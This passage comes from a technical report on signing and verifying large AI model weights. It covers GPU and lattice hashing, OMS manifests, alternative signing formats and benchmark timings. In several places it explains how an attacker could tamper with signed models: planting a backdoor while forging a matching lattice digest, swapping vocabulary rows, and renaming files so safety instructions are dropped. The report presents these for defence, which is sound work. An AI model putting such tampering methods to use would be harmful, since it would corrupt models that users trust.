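| 1 file of 140 GB, one core per file | 112 s | 112 s | 140 s |
| Any of these layouts, in 1 GB chunks | 7 s | 20 s | 140 s |

A single 140 GB file gains nothing from per-file parallelism, because L equals S and 15 of the 16 cores sit idle. The three-file layout, which Transformers would probably produce by default, also takes far longer than the best possible time. Hashing chunks in parallel removes this limit for every layout.

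Six cores are enough for the local drive, since together they can hash 7.5 GB/s and the drive delivers at most 7 GB/s. A single core keeps up with network storage. An operator who finds verification slow should therefore measure the storage before looking for a faster hash function. If the data arrives over a network, the program can hash it during the download.

### Hashing on the GPU

GPUs can hash weights quickly because they have thousands of small cores and very fast memory, and the weights have to be loaded into GPU memory anyway. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a system that hashes the weights on the GPU, for two reasons besides speed. First, some servers use NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology, which can move data from storage to the GPU without passing it through the CPU's memory, so a CPU-based check would force the data onto a slower route. Second, hashing on the GPU checks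 the copy of the weights that the model will use, which gives an attacker on the machine less opportunity to change them between the check and their use.

Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and each GPU thread hashes one block. A second GPU program then joins the digests in pairs until one remains. PyTorch keeps each tensor in one piece but scatters the tensors across GPU memory, which makes hashing them harder. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this.

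The coalesced version copies all the tensors into one continuous block of memory and builds a Merkle tree over it. This is simple but needs as much extra memory as the weights take up. If each of the eight machines in the example held 17.5 GB of weights on one GPU, it would need another 17.5 GB for the copy.

The per-layer version builds a separate tree for each tensor (the paper calls each tensor a layer) and then combines the roots. It needs no copy, and its per-tensor digests show which tensors have changed. But small tensors cannot occupy the whole GPU, so this version is typically the slowest. The slowdown is greatest for ResNet152, an image model, because its 60 million parameters are spread over 932 tensors.

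The in-place version also leaves the tensors where they are. A lookup table gives each thread the address and length of its block, and a single tree covers all the blocks. It was the fastest version in most tests, and for the largest model it used only 54 MB of extra memory.

Gan and Ghodsi tested six models on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and compared it with a CPU program based on Python's standard hashing library, running on a 64-core machine. The in-place Merkle tree was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU program, with the highest figure for SHA-3, a newer standard hash function, on GPT2-XL. The gains were smaller with SHA-256, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across all three versions, because the CPU has special instructions for it. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the best SHA-256 speedup was 52.4 times.

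### Is the comparison fair?

The CPU program hashes the model as one sequential stream, so it uses only one of the 64 cores. The experiment therefore changes both the processor and the method of hashing. A Merkle tree would also let the CPU use all its cores. With SHA-256 and perfect scaling, 64 cores would be 64 times as fast as one, a larger speedup than the best GPU result. Real programs don't scale perfectly, but in Sigstore's early benchmark, hashing falcon-7b on a CPU became about ten times as fast with some 14 chunks running in parallel, excluding the fixed overhead.

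For SHA-3, the GPU would probably still be faster, though its 269-fold speedup would shrink to about 4-fold against a perfectly parallel CPU program. For SHA-256, the experiment gives no good evidence that a GPU is faster than an efficiently used server CPU. It does show that a GPU can compute the hashes, which is useful if the weights bypass the CPU or the CPU is busy.

GPU hashing also saves less time in practice than the ratios suggest. The paper reports that hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. If the 26 seconds is for SHA-3, the GPU hashed roughly 6.4 GB of weights in about 0.1 seconds, or about 65 GB/s. At that rate, one machine's 17.5 GB share of the example model would take about 0.3 seconds. But a drive that delivers 7 GB/s needs 2.5 seconds to supply the data, and six CPU cores could hash it in the same time. GPU hashing therefore saves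 time mainly when the weights arrive much faster than 7 GB/s.

The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters, and the 140 GB model has 44 times as many. Gan and Ghodsi report no test on a model spread over several GPUs. Hashing should scale well because the blocks are independent. Dividing the model between machines is harder because each machine then holds only some of the signed blocks and cannot compute the root alone.

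### What Sentry signs

Sentry puts the digests into a signed statement in Sigstore's format. With one digest for the whole model, the statement is 558 bytes. With a digest for each tensor, it ranges from 12 KB for VGG19, which has 38 tensors, to 294 KB for ResNet152. At about 316 bytes per tensor, a statement for the example model's 723 tensors would be around 230 KB. Signing took 9 milliseconds for a single digest and up to 38 milliseconds for the longest statement.

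Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory so that it can sign on the GPU. There is little reason to do this, because signing takes so little of the total time.

The algorithms printed in the paper hash only the tensors' contents, not their names or shapes, and use no prefixes to distinguish blocks from parents. The coalesced version also pads the end of the data, so a signer should record the original length. A careful implementation would put all this information into the signed statement. It would also add separate digests for the small files, which never pass through Sentry's tree. Otherwise, the signature would cover only part of the model.

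Sentry's digests also differ from the SHA-256 file digests that publishers normally sign, so a user can check a model with Sentry only if its publisher signed a Sentry digest. Publishers who want to offer such digests may not have to write their own GPU code, because NVIDIA's cuPQC library includes SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256), SHA-3 and functions for building Merkle trees and checking proofs.

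### Lattice hashing

Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which replaces the tree with addition. *HexaMorphHash HMH* (2025), which proposes another hash function of this kind, calls the general method "randomize-then-combine". An ordinary hash function h turns each block, together with its position, into a list of random-looking numbers. The digest is the sum of these lists, with each place in the list added separately and any overflow discarded:

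D = h(1 ‖ b₁) + h(2 ‖ b₂) + … + h(n ‖ bₙ) mod q

In a toy version with lists of two numbers and q = 10, suppose three blocks give (3, 8), (9, 4) and (5, 5). The sums are 17 and 17, so the digest is (7, 7). If the signer replaces the second block with one that gives (1, 6), they can update the digest without processing the other blocks. Subtracting (9, 4) and adding (1, 6) gives (9, 9) modulo 10, the same result as adding up all three blocks again.

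An update therefore takes two block hashes, one subtraction and one addition, regardless of the model's size. A Merkle tree needs one block hash and about 24 parents for the example model, plus a stored copy of the tree. The difference is less useful for signing models, because full fine-tuning changes almost every block and the signer has to hash nearly everything again with either method. Datasets benefit more, because people often add or remove single records. The sum also doesn't depend on the order of processing, so Sentry can authenticate a dataset while the training program shuffles it. For models, Gan and Ghodsi used this property to add up small tensors while the GPU was still working on large ones, which made the per-layer version 5 to 41% faster.

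The security of a lattice hash depends on the short integer solution problem. Given many random lists of numbers, the attacker has to find small whole-number multipliers, not all zero, so that the multiplied lists add up to zero modulo q. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) shows that an efficient way of finding collisions in a basic lattice hash would also solve this problem. But the problem is hard only if the lists are long enough.

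Sentry's lists seem much too short. Gan and Ghodsi set the digest to 64 bytes, which holds 32 numbers of 16 bits. Lewi, Kim and colleagues (2019), whose version of lattice hashing Sentry follows, use 1,024 numbers of 16 bits, or 2,048 bytes, which they estimate gives at least 200 bits of security. A lattice hash needs a longer digest than an ordinary hash function, for which 64 bytes would be ample, because an attacker can exploit the addition by preparing many variants of many blocks and searching for a combination that gives the right total.

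The 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks, each with 4,096 two-byte weights. An attacker could plant a backdoor, then take about 4 million other blocks and make some 5 million variants of each by flipping the lowest bit in a couple of dozen weights. These flips would barely affect the model. David Wagner's generalised birthday algorithm (2002) could then find a selection of variants that restores the signed digest, after roughly 2⁴⁴ block hashes. A few GPUs could feasibly do this much work, whereas finding a collision in SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

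Using the longer digest would fix this, but it would also be slower, because each 8,192-byte block would produce a 2,048-byte list, which takes longer to generate and add. Gan and Ghodsi report that their GPU lattice hash is 5 to 500 times as fast as a CPU version they wrote themselves. Those results are for the short digest and may not carry over to a secure one.

### The index in Algorithm 4

A lattice hash combines blocks by addition, which ignores order, so it has to hash each block together with its position. The text of the Sentry paper describes joining each block with its index. But Algorithm 4, the pseudocode for the optimised per-layer version, joins block j of tensor i only with i, the tensor's number. A program that followed the pseudocode would give every block in a tensor the same number, so an attacker could rearrange those blocks without changing the digest.

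This would allow a simple attack on the example model. Its output tensor has one row for each piece of text in the vocabulary. Each row has 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 16,384 bytes, which is exactly two blocks. Swapping the rows for "yes" and "no" just moves four blocks within the tensor. The digest stays the same, so the signature remains valid, but the model now writes "no" where it would have written "yes".

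Using only the block's position within its tensor would not be enough either, because an attacker could swap two whole tensors of the same shape, such as a layer's key and value tensors, without changing the model's digest. Each hash should include both the tensor's number and the block's position within it, or a single count that runs through the whole model in a fixed order. Algorithm 4 may contain a misprint, and the text describes the safer method. Sentry's Merkle trees don't have this problem, because swapping two different blocks changes their parent hashes.

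### The Intel Labs framework

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a framework that would combine GPU hashing with hardware that can provide proof of the checks it has run. They implemented SHA-256 and SHA-384 (a related function with a longer digest) on Intel GPUs, and they describe connections to PyTorch and to Atlas, a system for recording how a model was made. For models that do not fit into GPU memory, their design loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each, and builds a Merkle tree from the digests.

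The paper claims a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than 1,000 GB/s. By its own figures, that is about as fast as a typical GPU can read its own memory. Moving the data to the GPU takes much longer. A common connection between CPU and GPU, PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes, carries about 32 GB/s, so a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. According to the paper's conclusion, the time to verify a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, which would be at least 10 milliseconds per gigabyte. The paper has no table of measured times, and its "Performance Results" section is empty. The claim of less than a millisecond is therefore unsupported and probably wrong for a complete check.

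The printed code raises another doubt about speed. The SHA-384 program processes two inputs at once but hashes the blocks of each input in order, so its speed comes from hashing many models or chunks in parallel. The PyTorch loader, however, passes a whole model file to the hash function as a single input. If the function computes ordinary SHA-384, the GPU has to process the blocks in order, just as a CPU does, and one GPU thread is much slower than one CPU core. To hash in parallel, the loader would have to split the file into chunks, as the framework's streaming design does.

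Spoczynski and Melara also suggest that batch processing can often reduce the growth in total verification time from linear to logarithmic. This cannot be true of a first check, because every byte must be hashed at least once. A Merkle tree speeds up only later checks, and only if the verifier can be sure which parts have not changed.

The hardware protection depends on future equipment. Intel TDX already isolates a virtual machine so that the host's software cannot read or change its memory, and TDX Connect is meant to extend this isolation to GPUs. The paper's table lists GPU hashing, the speed-up and the PyTorch integration as available now, and hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as requiring TDX Connect. Without this hardware, someone who controls the host can change the weights in GPU memory after the check or make the checking program report success. The paper's PyTorch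 loader also reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could replace the file between the two reads.

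## Building the manifest and signing it

The publisher now has a digest for each of the 42 files and needs one string to sign. Joining all the files end to end and hashing the result is insecure even with a perfect hash function, though it would be simpler than using separate digests.

### Why joining the files end to end fails

Suppose one file contains "xy" and the next contains "z". Joining them gives "xyz". Files containing "x" and "yz" join into the same three bytes, so they have the same digest, and a signature on one pair is valid for the other.

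An attacker could use this against the example model. If the signer sorts the files by name with capitals first, `USE_POLICY.md` comes directly before `chat_template.jinja`. The attacker can move the last page of the policy to the top of the template. The joined bytes stay the same, but the model receives a page of legal text in every conversation. The attacker could also move the first lines of the template, which may contain the publisher's safety instructions, to the end of the policy, so the model never receives them. Renaming a file works too, as long as the order stays the same, because the joined bytes don't include names.

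Let E be the rule that turns a folder F, meaning a set of paths and contents, into the bytes to hash. E is safe only if E(F) = E(F′) implies F = F′. One way to achieve this is to write the length before each piece, so that xy and z become "2:xy1:z", while x and yz become "1:x2:yz". Another is to replace each piece with its digest. All SHA-256 digests are 32 bytes long, so the boundaries between them are fixed, and H(xy) ‖ H(z) differs from H(x) ‖ H(yz) unless someone finds a collision. A manifest uses the second method and adds the file names.

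### What the manifest must fix

The signer and the verifier work on different machines, often years apart. They must produce the same manifest from the same folder, so they need to agree on five things.

The first is how to write paths. Users store the model in different places, so paths have to start from the model folder. Windows separates folders with a backslash and Linux with a slash. Linux treats `Config.json` and `config.json` as two files, while Windows normally treats them as one. The letter "é" can be encoded as one character or two, and both versions look the same on screen. Publishers can avoid most of these problems by using plain lower-case names. A verifier should also reject any path that leads out of the folder, such as one that begins with `../`. Sigstore's *Releases* lists fixes in version 1.1.0 of the signing library for several file path bugs, including one that occurred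 when the user signed the current folder.

The order of the files matters because operating systems don't list them in any guaranteed order. Sorting them by path solves this.

The manifest is normally JSON, a text format for structured data that allows different spacing and field order, so the same list can be written as different bytes. CoSAI recommends converting the manifest to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before signing. The signer can also store the exact bytes they signed, as OMS does. The verifier then checks the signature on those bytes before interpreting them and doesn't have to reproduce the original formatting.

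The manifest also has to name the hash algorithm. The signing library supports SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, and a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters could have come from either SHA-256 or BLAKE3.

If the signer hashes chunks separately, the manifest must record which bytes of which file each digest covers. According to Sigstore's documentation, the library's `shard_size` option sets the size of these chunks, 1 GB by default. Despite its name, `chunk_size` sets only how much data the program reads at a time, 1 MB by default, and does not affect the digests.

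### The layers of an OMS signature

In Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, the library signs a model by hashing its folder to make a manifest, wrapping the manifest in a payload, signing the payload and writing the result to a separate file, usually `model.sig`. CoSAI prefers a separate file because putting signatures inside the weight files would require a different solution for each format, and the number of formats is growing.

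The signature file has three layers, one inside another.

The outer layer is a Sigstore bundle, a JSON file that contains the signed data and the material needed to check it. With Sigstore signing, this material is the short-lived certificate and the log entry. With an ordinary certificate, it is the certificate chain, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. The file has the same structure for every signing method, so a company can change how it manages keys without changing the file format. The verifier must get the expected identity or key from elsewhere.

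The middle layer is a DSSE envelope. DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, a small format that keeps a signature and the signed data together. It has three fields: the data, a label for the type of data, and the signature. The signer signs the label as well as the data, in this form:

"DSSEv1" ‖ length of the label ‖ label ‖ length of the data ‖ data

A space separates the parts. For OMS the label is `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, which has 28 characters. If the data is 6,200 bytes long, the signed string begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 6200`. The lengths solve the "xy" and "z" problem because they prevent an attacker from moving a character from the label to the data. The label prevents a program from accepting a signature made on a different kind of document.

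The inner layer is an in-toto statement. in-toto is a framework for signed claims about software, and its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with four fields: the statement's type, a `subject`, a `predicateType` and a `predicate`. The subject identifies the artifacts by name and digest, the predicate contains the claim about them, and the predicate type specifies how to interpret the claim. A build system might use the predicate to record which source code it compiled, while OMS uses it to list the files in the model.

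### One subject or a list of subjects

The project's documentation is inconsistent about where the file list is. According to the README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the subjects are "a list of (file path, digest) pairs", but according to the library's main documentation page, a custom predicate identifies all the components of the model.

The second description matches the current code. An OMS signature has exactly one subject, the whole model, identified by a root digest computed from all the file digests. The predicate lists the individual files under `resources`. A verification walkthrough by hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* follows the same structure. The verifier extracts the predicate, compares its list of resources with freshly computed digests, and then checks the global digest.

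The README sentence is probably left over from an earlier design. The same wording appears on the PyPI package page for version 0.3.0, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, and the release notes for that version list a "new format for the signing payload". Before then, the developers had tried both arrangements. Maruseac's commit *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes* used a single hash of all the chunk digests as the subject. His later commit, *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, listed every chunk as a separate subject.

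The second commit message also explains why a list of subjects is dangerous. A general in-toto tool computes one file's digest and passes the file if the digest matches any subject. Maruseac warned that such a tool could miss renamed or deleted files, files with swapped names, and chunks in the wrong order. If someone deleted the prompt template from the example model, each of the other 41 files would still pass. With a single subject, no file's digest matches the statement, so a general tool rejects every file and the user has to run a program that checks the whole list.

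### The manifest for the 140 GB model

A shortened statement for the example model looks like this. The digests are invented, and dots replace the beginnings of the two type identifiers.

```json
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "example-70b", "digest": {"sha256": "b81c...07fe"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
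      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", ".github",
                       ".gitignore", "model.sig"]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "LICENSE", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "19d2...4ac0"},
      {"name": "README.md", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e035...91b7"},
      ...
      {"name": "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
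       "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "7c4e...d2f8"},
      ...
      {"name": "tokenizer_config.json",
       "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "5fa9...330d"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The `serialization` part records how the signer hashed the folder, so the verifier can use the same settings automatically. If the signer chose to hash in chunks, each entry's name also includes the chunk's start and end, as in `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors:0:1000000000`. Each 4.7 GB weight file then needs five entries, four for full gigabytes and one for the remainder. With BLAKE3, the library ignores a request for chunks and lists whole files, because BLAKE3 already works in parallel.

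Without unnecessary spaces, an entry takes about 140 bytes for a whole weight file and about 160 bytes for a chunk. These sizes give the following estimates for the whole statement.

| Listing | Entries | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per file | 42 | 6 KB |
| 1 GB chunks | 162 | 26 KB |
| 1 MB chunks | 141,000 | 23 MB |
| 8,192-byte chunks | 17 million | 2.8 GB |

The envelope stores the statement in base64, which adds a third to these sizes, and the certificate and log proof add a few kilobytes. The first two rows are negligible beside 140 GB of weights. The third would be a nuisance, and it is a realistic case because the sample entries in Maruseac's second commit use chunks of 1,000,000 bytes. Version 0.3.0 raised the default to 1 GB. For chunks of a few kilobytes, a list is impractical and a signer needs a Merkle tree.

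Publishers who split their weights into 30 files lose little by keeping the default of one manifest entry per file, and their digests match the ones hubs display. Listing chunks is better for a publisher with one 140 GB file. It also lets a machine check part of a file, which a later section covers.

### What the root digest leaves out

To compute the root digest, the library takes the entries in sorted order, joins their raw digests and applies SHA-256:

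R = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ d₄₂)

The verifier recomputes R from the list and rejects the signature if the result differs from the digest in the subject. This check adds little security within an OMS signature, because the signer signed both the list and R. It does catch a faulty signing program that produces an R that doesn't match its list.

The root digest is more useful outside the signature. CoSAI suggests that it could be used to refer to the whole model in other supply chain documents, such as SLSA attestations, which record how an artifact was built. But R covers the digests, not the file names. An attacker could rename `USE_POLICY.md` to `chat_template.jinja` and the real template to `chat_template.old`. The contents would stay in the same sorted order, so R would not change, but the model would receive the usage policy in place of the user's messages. The OMS signature detects this because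 the signed list includes the names, but a program that checks only the root digest in an attestation would miss it.

The root digest also depends on the signer's settings. The same 42 files have one root digest if the signer hashes them whole, another if the signer splits them into 1 GB chunks, and a third if the signer ignores the README. Two organisations can therefore attest to identical models under different digests. An attestation about a signed model could instead refer to the digest of the complete in-toto statement, which also covers the names and settings. The user would then check the attestation, the OMS signature and the files, in that order.

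The standard statement also has no field for a version number, which affects the list as well as the root. A verifier therefore cannot tell from the manifest whether a hub has served an old release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional section for such custom fields, but support for it is still to come. Until then, a publisher can write the version in a signed file such as the README, and the user can compare it with the version they expected.

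### Attestations that arrive later

New information about a model often arrives after the publisher has signed it. A testing company may publish a score a month later, or an auditor may confirm where the data came from. Each can sign an attestation, and the natural place for it is the model folder. Adding it there would make the original signature fail, though, because the strict check from the section on choosing files rejects any file that the manifest doesn't list. The signature would also fail if someone added a line to an attestations file that the publisher had already signed with the rest of the model. In both cases, the publisher would have to sign the model again after every new attestation.

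In December 2025, Bean proposed in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* that the library leave attestation files out of signatures by default. It would ignore every file whose name ends in `.sig` or `.sigstore.json`, and a file called `claims.jsonl` that collects attestations. People could then add attestations throughout a model's life without affecting its signature. A new option would let users turn the exclusion off.

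The project has not released this change. In April 2026 Bean reported that it was blocked pending a more general proposal from Maruseac on how to handle exclusions, and he turned the request back into a draft. The latest release as of May 2026, version 1.1.1 from October 2025, does not leave attestations out by default.

Publishers can get the same result today by creating a folder called `attestations` before signing and adding it to the ignore list. The signature then stays valid when someone adds files there later. Users can instead pass `--ignore_unsigned_files`, added in version 1.1.0, which accepts any file that the manifest doesn't list. This also solves the problem with attestations, but the ignored folder is much safer because the flag lets an attacker add a `model.safetensors` that Transformers will load in place of the signed weights.

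If attestations are kept outside the signature, a hostile hub can remove them without anyone noticing. Suppose a security company finds a backdoor in the 140 GB model and publishes an attestation about it. The hub can delete the attestation, and the 42 signed files will still pass verification. A user can require certain attestations, such as a test result signed by a particular laboratory, and refuse the model if one is missing, but they can't require a warning they don't know exists. Warnings therefore need to be published somewhere the hub doesn't control, such as a public log or the security company's website.

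This problem doesn't affect facts the publisher already knows when signing. CoSAI proposes adding a model card, a structured description of the model, as a new field in the statement, and the README mentions the same plan. A hub could not remove this field without breaking the signature, but the publisher would have to sign again to correct it.

### Checksum files, Git commits and OCI artifacts

Publishers who don't want to use OMS have three established alternatives. Each signs a list of digests in some form, but the digests cover different things.

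A signed checksum file is the oldest approach. `sha256sum` writes each file's digest and path on one line, and the publisher signs the resulting text file. Linux distributions have published their installation images this way for decades. For the example model, the file would be about 4 KB. Each digest covers one whole file's contents, as in an OMS signature with the default settings, and users can compare the digests with the ones on the hub. The checking tool comes with almost every Linux system. However, it checks only the listed files and doesn't report extra ones, and the checksum file normally doesn't name the hash algorithm.

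A second method is to sign a Git commit, the record of one version of a repository. The signature covers the text of the commit, which contains the digest of a tree object. The tree object lists file names and the digests of their contents, so the signature covers every file in that version. Weight files are too big to store this way, so repositories use git-lfs, and Git stores only a small text file, called a pointer, with the SHA-256 digest and size of the real file. To check a weight file against the signature, a verifier has to go from the commit to the tree, then to the pointer, and then to the weight file.

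Git normally hashes the first three with SHA-1, an older function for which researchers published a collision in 2017. Git now detects the known kinds of collision attack, and an outsider would still need to match an existing digest, which remains infeasible. An insider who prepares two versions of a Python file with the same digest in advance is a greater concern. Verification is also easy to get wrong, because `git verify-commit` checks the signature on the commit but not the files on disk. The user has to confirm separately that the small files are unchanged and that each weight file matches its pointer. People who download the model without Git have no commit to verify.

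OCI artifacts are the third alternative. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the standards for container images, which companies use to distribute server software. An OCI manifest lists the digest and size of each part, or layer, of a package, and signing tools sign the manifest's digest. According to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, its ModelPack specification builds on the OCI image standard and treats model files as opaque binaries. The tool KitOps packs models in a similar way.

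A layer's digest covers the layer as packed. Packing tools usually put files into a tar archive, which also records dates, owners and permissions, and they may compress it. Two people who pack the same weight file on different days can therefore get different digests, unless their tools set these details to fixed values. The manifest also doesn't list digests for the unpacked files, so although the check at download is sound, the user cannot easily repeat it later or compare the files with a copy from Hugging Face. ModelPack also allows a layer to hold a single raw file, in which case the layer's digest is the same as the file's.

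| Method | What the signer signs | What the digest of a weight file covers | What happens to an extra file in the model folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | A statement with paths, digests and settings | The contents of the file, or of each chunk | The check fails by default |
| Checksum file | A text list of digests and paths | The contents of the file | The usual tool does not notice it |
| Git commit | The commit, which leads to the files through a tree | The contents of the file, through a pointer | `git status` shows it unless an ignore rule hides it |
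| OCI artifact | The digest of the OCI manifest | Usually an archive that contains the file | Nothing checks the folder after unpacking |

CoSAI recommends OMS. It objects that the three other manifest formats it considers do more than a model signature needs: the OCI image format, SPDX for software inventories and C2PA for the origin of media files. That is a reasonable argument for simplicity, although a company that already runs its models in containers may prefer the tools it has. CoSAI also writes that Notary, a common tool for signing container images, doesn't scale to large models, but it gives no measurements. Signing is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Notary signs only a short description of the manifest, however large the layers are.

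A publisher can also combine the methods. Red Hat suggests putting the model and its OMS signature in the same OCI container. The registry's tools check the layers during the download, and the user can check the unpacked files against `model.sig` at any time afterward.

A signed manifest needs a new signature after every change, but the publisher can reuse the digests of unchanged files and so has less to hash. Red Hat criticizes the older method of signing the model as a single block because the publisher must sign everything again after a small change. No method needs the whole model in memory, because hash functions read their input piece by piece, although Red Hat argues that verifying a model signed as a single block does.

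### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It calls itself the first major model hub to offer signatures. Users can download the signature separately and check it with the open-source library.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signatures can't reveal changes made between training and release. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. This shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are the ones Meta released.

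NVIDIA also instructs users to download the certificate from the NGC service itself. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Operators should therefore download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel if they can, and keep it for later checks.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of possible breaking changes. The signature is an ordinary file in the model folder, so a publisher can upload it even to hubs that don't support signing.

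Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, is harder to assess. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that the developers integrated OMS into Kaggle, but it also calls the work an experiment and the implementation a prototype. In the prototype, the platform signed each upload in the background with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Uploaders would not need to do anything, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. The case study doesn't state how many models were signed or that the feature is open to everyone, so it is weak evidence of regular use.

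In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that models on Kaggle and Hugging Face came with no indication that they matched what their developers had trained.

The software is also still young. The package for version 1.1.1 is labelled "Alpha", although the developers had described version 1.0 as stable. Version 1.0.1 restored support for older signatures already in production, including their bugs. Some of these signatures may be NVIDIA's, since it began signing a month before version 1.0 was released. Version 1.0.1 also fixed a serious error in the command-line scripts. After a failed verification, the scripts also printed that verification had passed and reported success to the calling program. An automated deployment that relied on this result would have accepted an altered model.

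## Checking the whole model before it is loaded

Loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code, so a verifier has to finish every check before deserialisation, the step in which a program turns stored bytes into objects in memory. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. The signature file for the 140 GB model is little more than 10 KB, and if it is invalid, there is no reason to hash the weights or even download them.

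### The steps in order

The operator first decides which signer, model and version to accept. CoSAI wants consumers to set and enforce such rules themselves so that they can react to a compromise more easily. An operator who learns that someone has taken over a publisher's account can stop trusting that account the same day, without waiting for the hub. The verifier then works through six steps.

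1. Obtain the signature file, `model.sig`. If it is missing, stop.
2. Check the signature on the stored statement and compare the signer's identity with the expected one.
3. Compare the model's name and version with the expected ones.
4. Hash the files with the settings that the signed statement gives.
5. Compare the resulting paths and digests with the signed list, and stop if any file is missing, altered or extra.
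6. Load the model from the copy that passed.

In step 2, the verifier should compare the complete identity. If an automated job on GitHub signed the model, the identity contains the repository, the workflow file and the branch, as an example in Sigstore's README shows. A rule that accepted any job in the publisher's organisation would also accept a model signed by a test job.

Step 3 is easy to miss because the library's verification command has no option for an expected name or version. An OMS statement has no version field and usually names the model after the folder the publisher signed. The operator can instead store the digest of the complete statement and accept only a statement that matches it. This method, called digest pinning, fixes the name and all 42 files at once.

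The operator also has to choose a version of the checking program. IBM's instructions install version 1.1.1 of the library, which does not produce the false success messages that the early scripts did.

### Modelstamp

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that saves a model as a pickle file or in the related joblib format, with a manifest beside it. The loading function reads the manifest, checks its authentication if the user has turned this on, and confirms that the model file exists. It then checks the file's size, its SHA-256 digest and the installed software versions against the manifest, in that order, and only then deserialises the file. The size check takes almost no time and catches an incomplete download before any hashing.

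The normal loading function always stops if a digest is wrong, but by default it only gives a warning if software versions differ. The software check is useful because unchanged weights can behave differently under another version of a library, which signatures on the model don't cover. In 14 tests, Modelstamp reported every relevant change and ignored unrelated ones. But it tracks packages for classical machine learning, such as scikit-learn and XGBoost, and not PyTorch or Transformers, so the software check would be of little use for the 140 GB model.

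Modelstamp's optional authentication is not a public signature. It uses HMAC, which computes a short tag from the manifest and a secret key:

t = HMAC(K, M)

The verifier needs the same key K to recompute the tag, so anyone who can check a manifest can also forge one. If the operator's eight machines shared a key, an intruder on one of them could produce models that the other seven would accept. An intruder who found only a public key could not do this.

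Dhekne also tested eight attacks. Modelstamp stopped four: altering a model file, editing a digest, replacing a signed pair of files with an unsigned one, and supplying a pair with a tag from an unknown key. The other four succeeded: replacing both the model and an unsigned manifest, editing the description in an unsigned manifest, forging a tag with the shared key, and supplying an older pair that had once been valid. Dhekne predicted all eight results from the design, so they confirm that the library works as described but don't measure how well it would resist real attackers.

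On Dhekne's test machine, Modelstamp hashed 1 GiB in 3.3 seconds, or about 0.32 GB/s. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take more than seven minutes.

### Kliukovkin's test on Kubernetes

Many operators run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and restarts programs across a group of machines. It starts them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers (packaged programs) that run together on one machine. KServe, a model-serving platform for Kubernetes, can add a container called the storage initialiser to a pod. This container downloads the model and exits before the model server starts.

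In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Georgii Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, measured how long it takes to deliver and check a model. He used one cloud machine with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The object store and the container registry ran on the same machine, so internet speed did not affect the results.

The artifacts were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each contained a tiny working model padded with random data. The padding is a fair substitute for real weights when measuring delivery, which depends on the number of bytes, but the times don't include loading real weights onto a GPU. Kliukovkin reports the median of ten runs, or five for the largest size.

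The study describes four ways to deliver a model. In the first two, the container software fetches an OCI container image. In the third, the storage initialiser fetches the OCI image instead. In the fourth, the storage initialiser downloads ordinary files from an object store or a hub.

| Path | Address begins with | What fetches the model | Does the machine keep a copy for later pods? |
|---|---|---|---|
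| Model image in a helper container | `oci://` | Container software | Yes |
| Model image attached as a volume | `oci+native://` | Container software | Yes |
| Model image fetched at startup | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initialiser | No |
| Ordinary files | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | Storage initialiser | No |

Kliukovkin measured all of them except `oci+fetch://`, which the project had not yet merged. For the 140 GB artifact, the first start took about 76 minutes with either image method and 39 minutes with ordinary files. The container software was slower because it wrote the image to disk and then unpacked it onto the same disk.

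### Hashing during the download or afterwards

In a separate test, Kliukovkin compared two times to compute SHA-256: while the data arrives, and in a second pass after the download.

| | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing after the download | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

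At 140 GB, hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%. The second pass added 53.4%, or almost 20 minutes.

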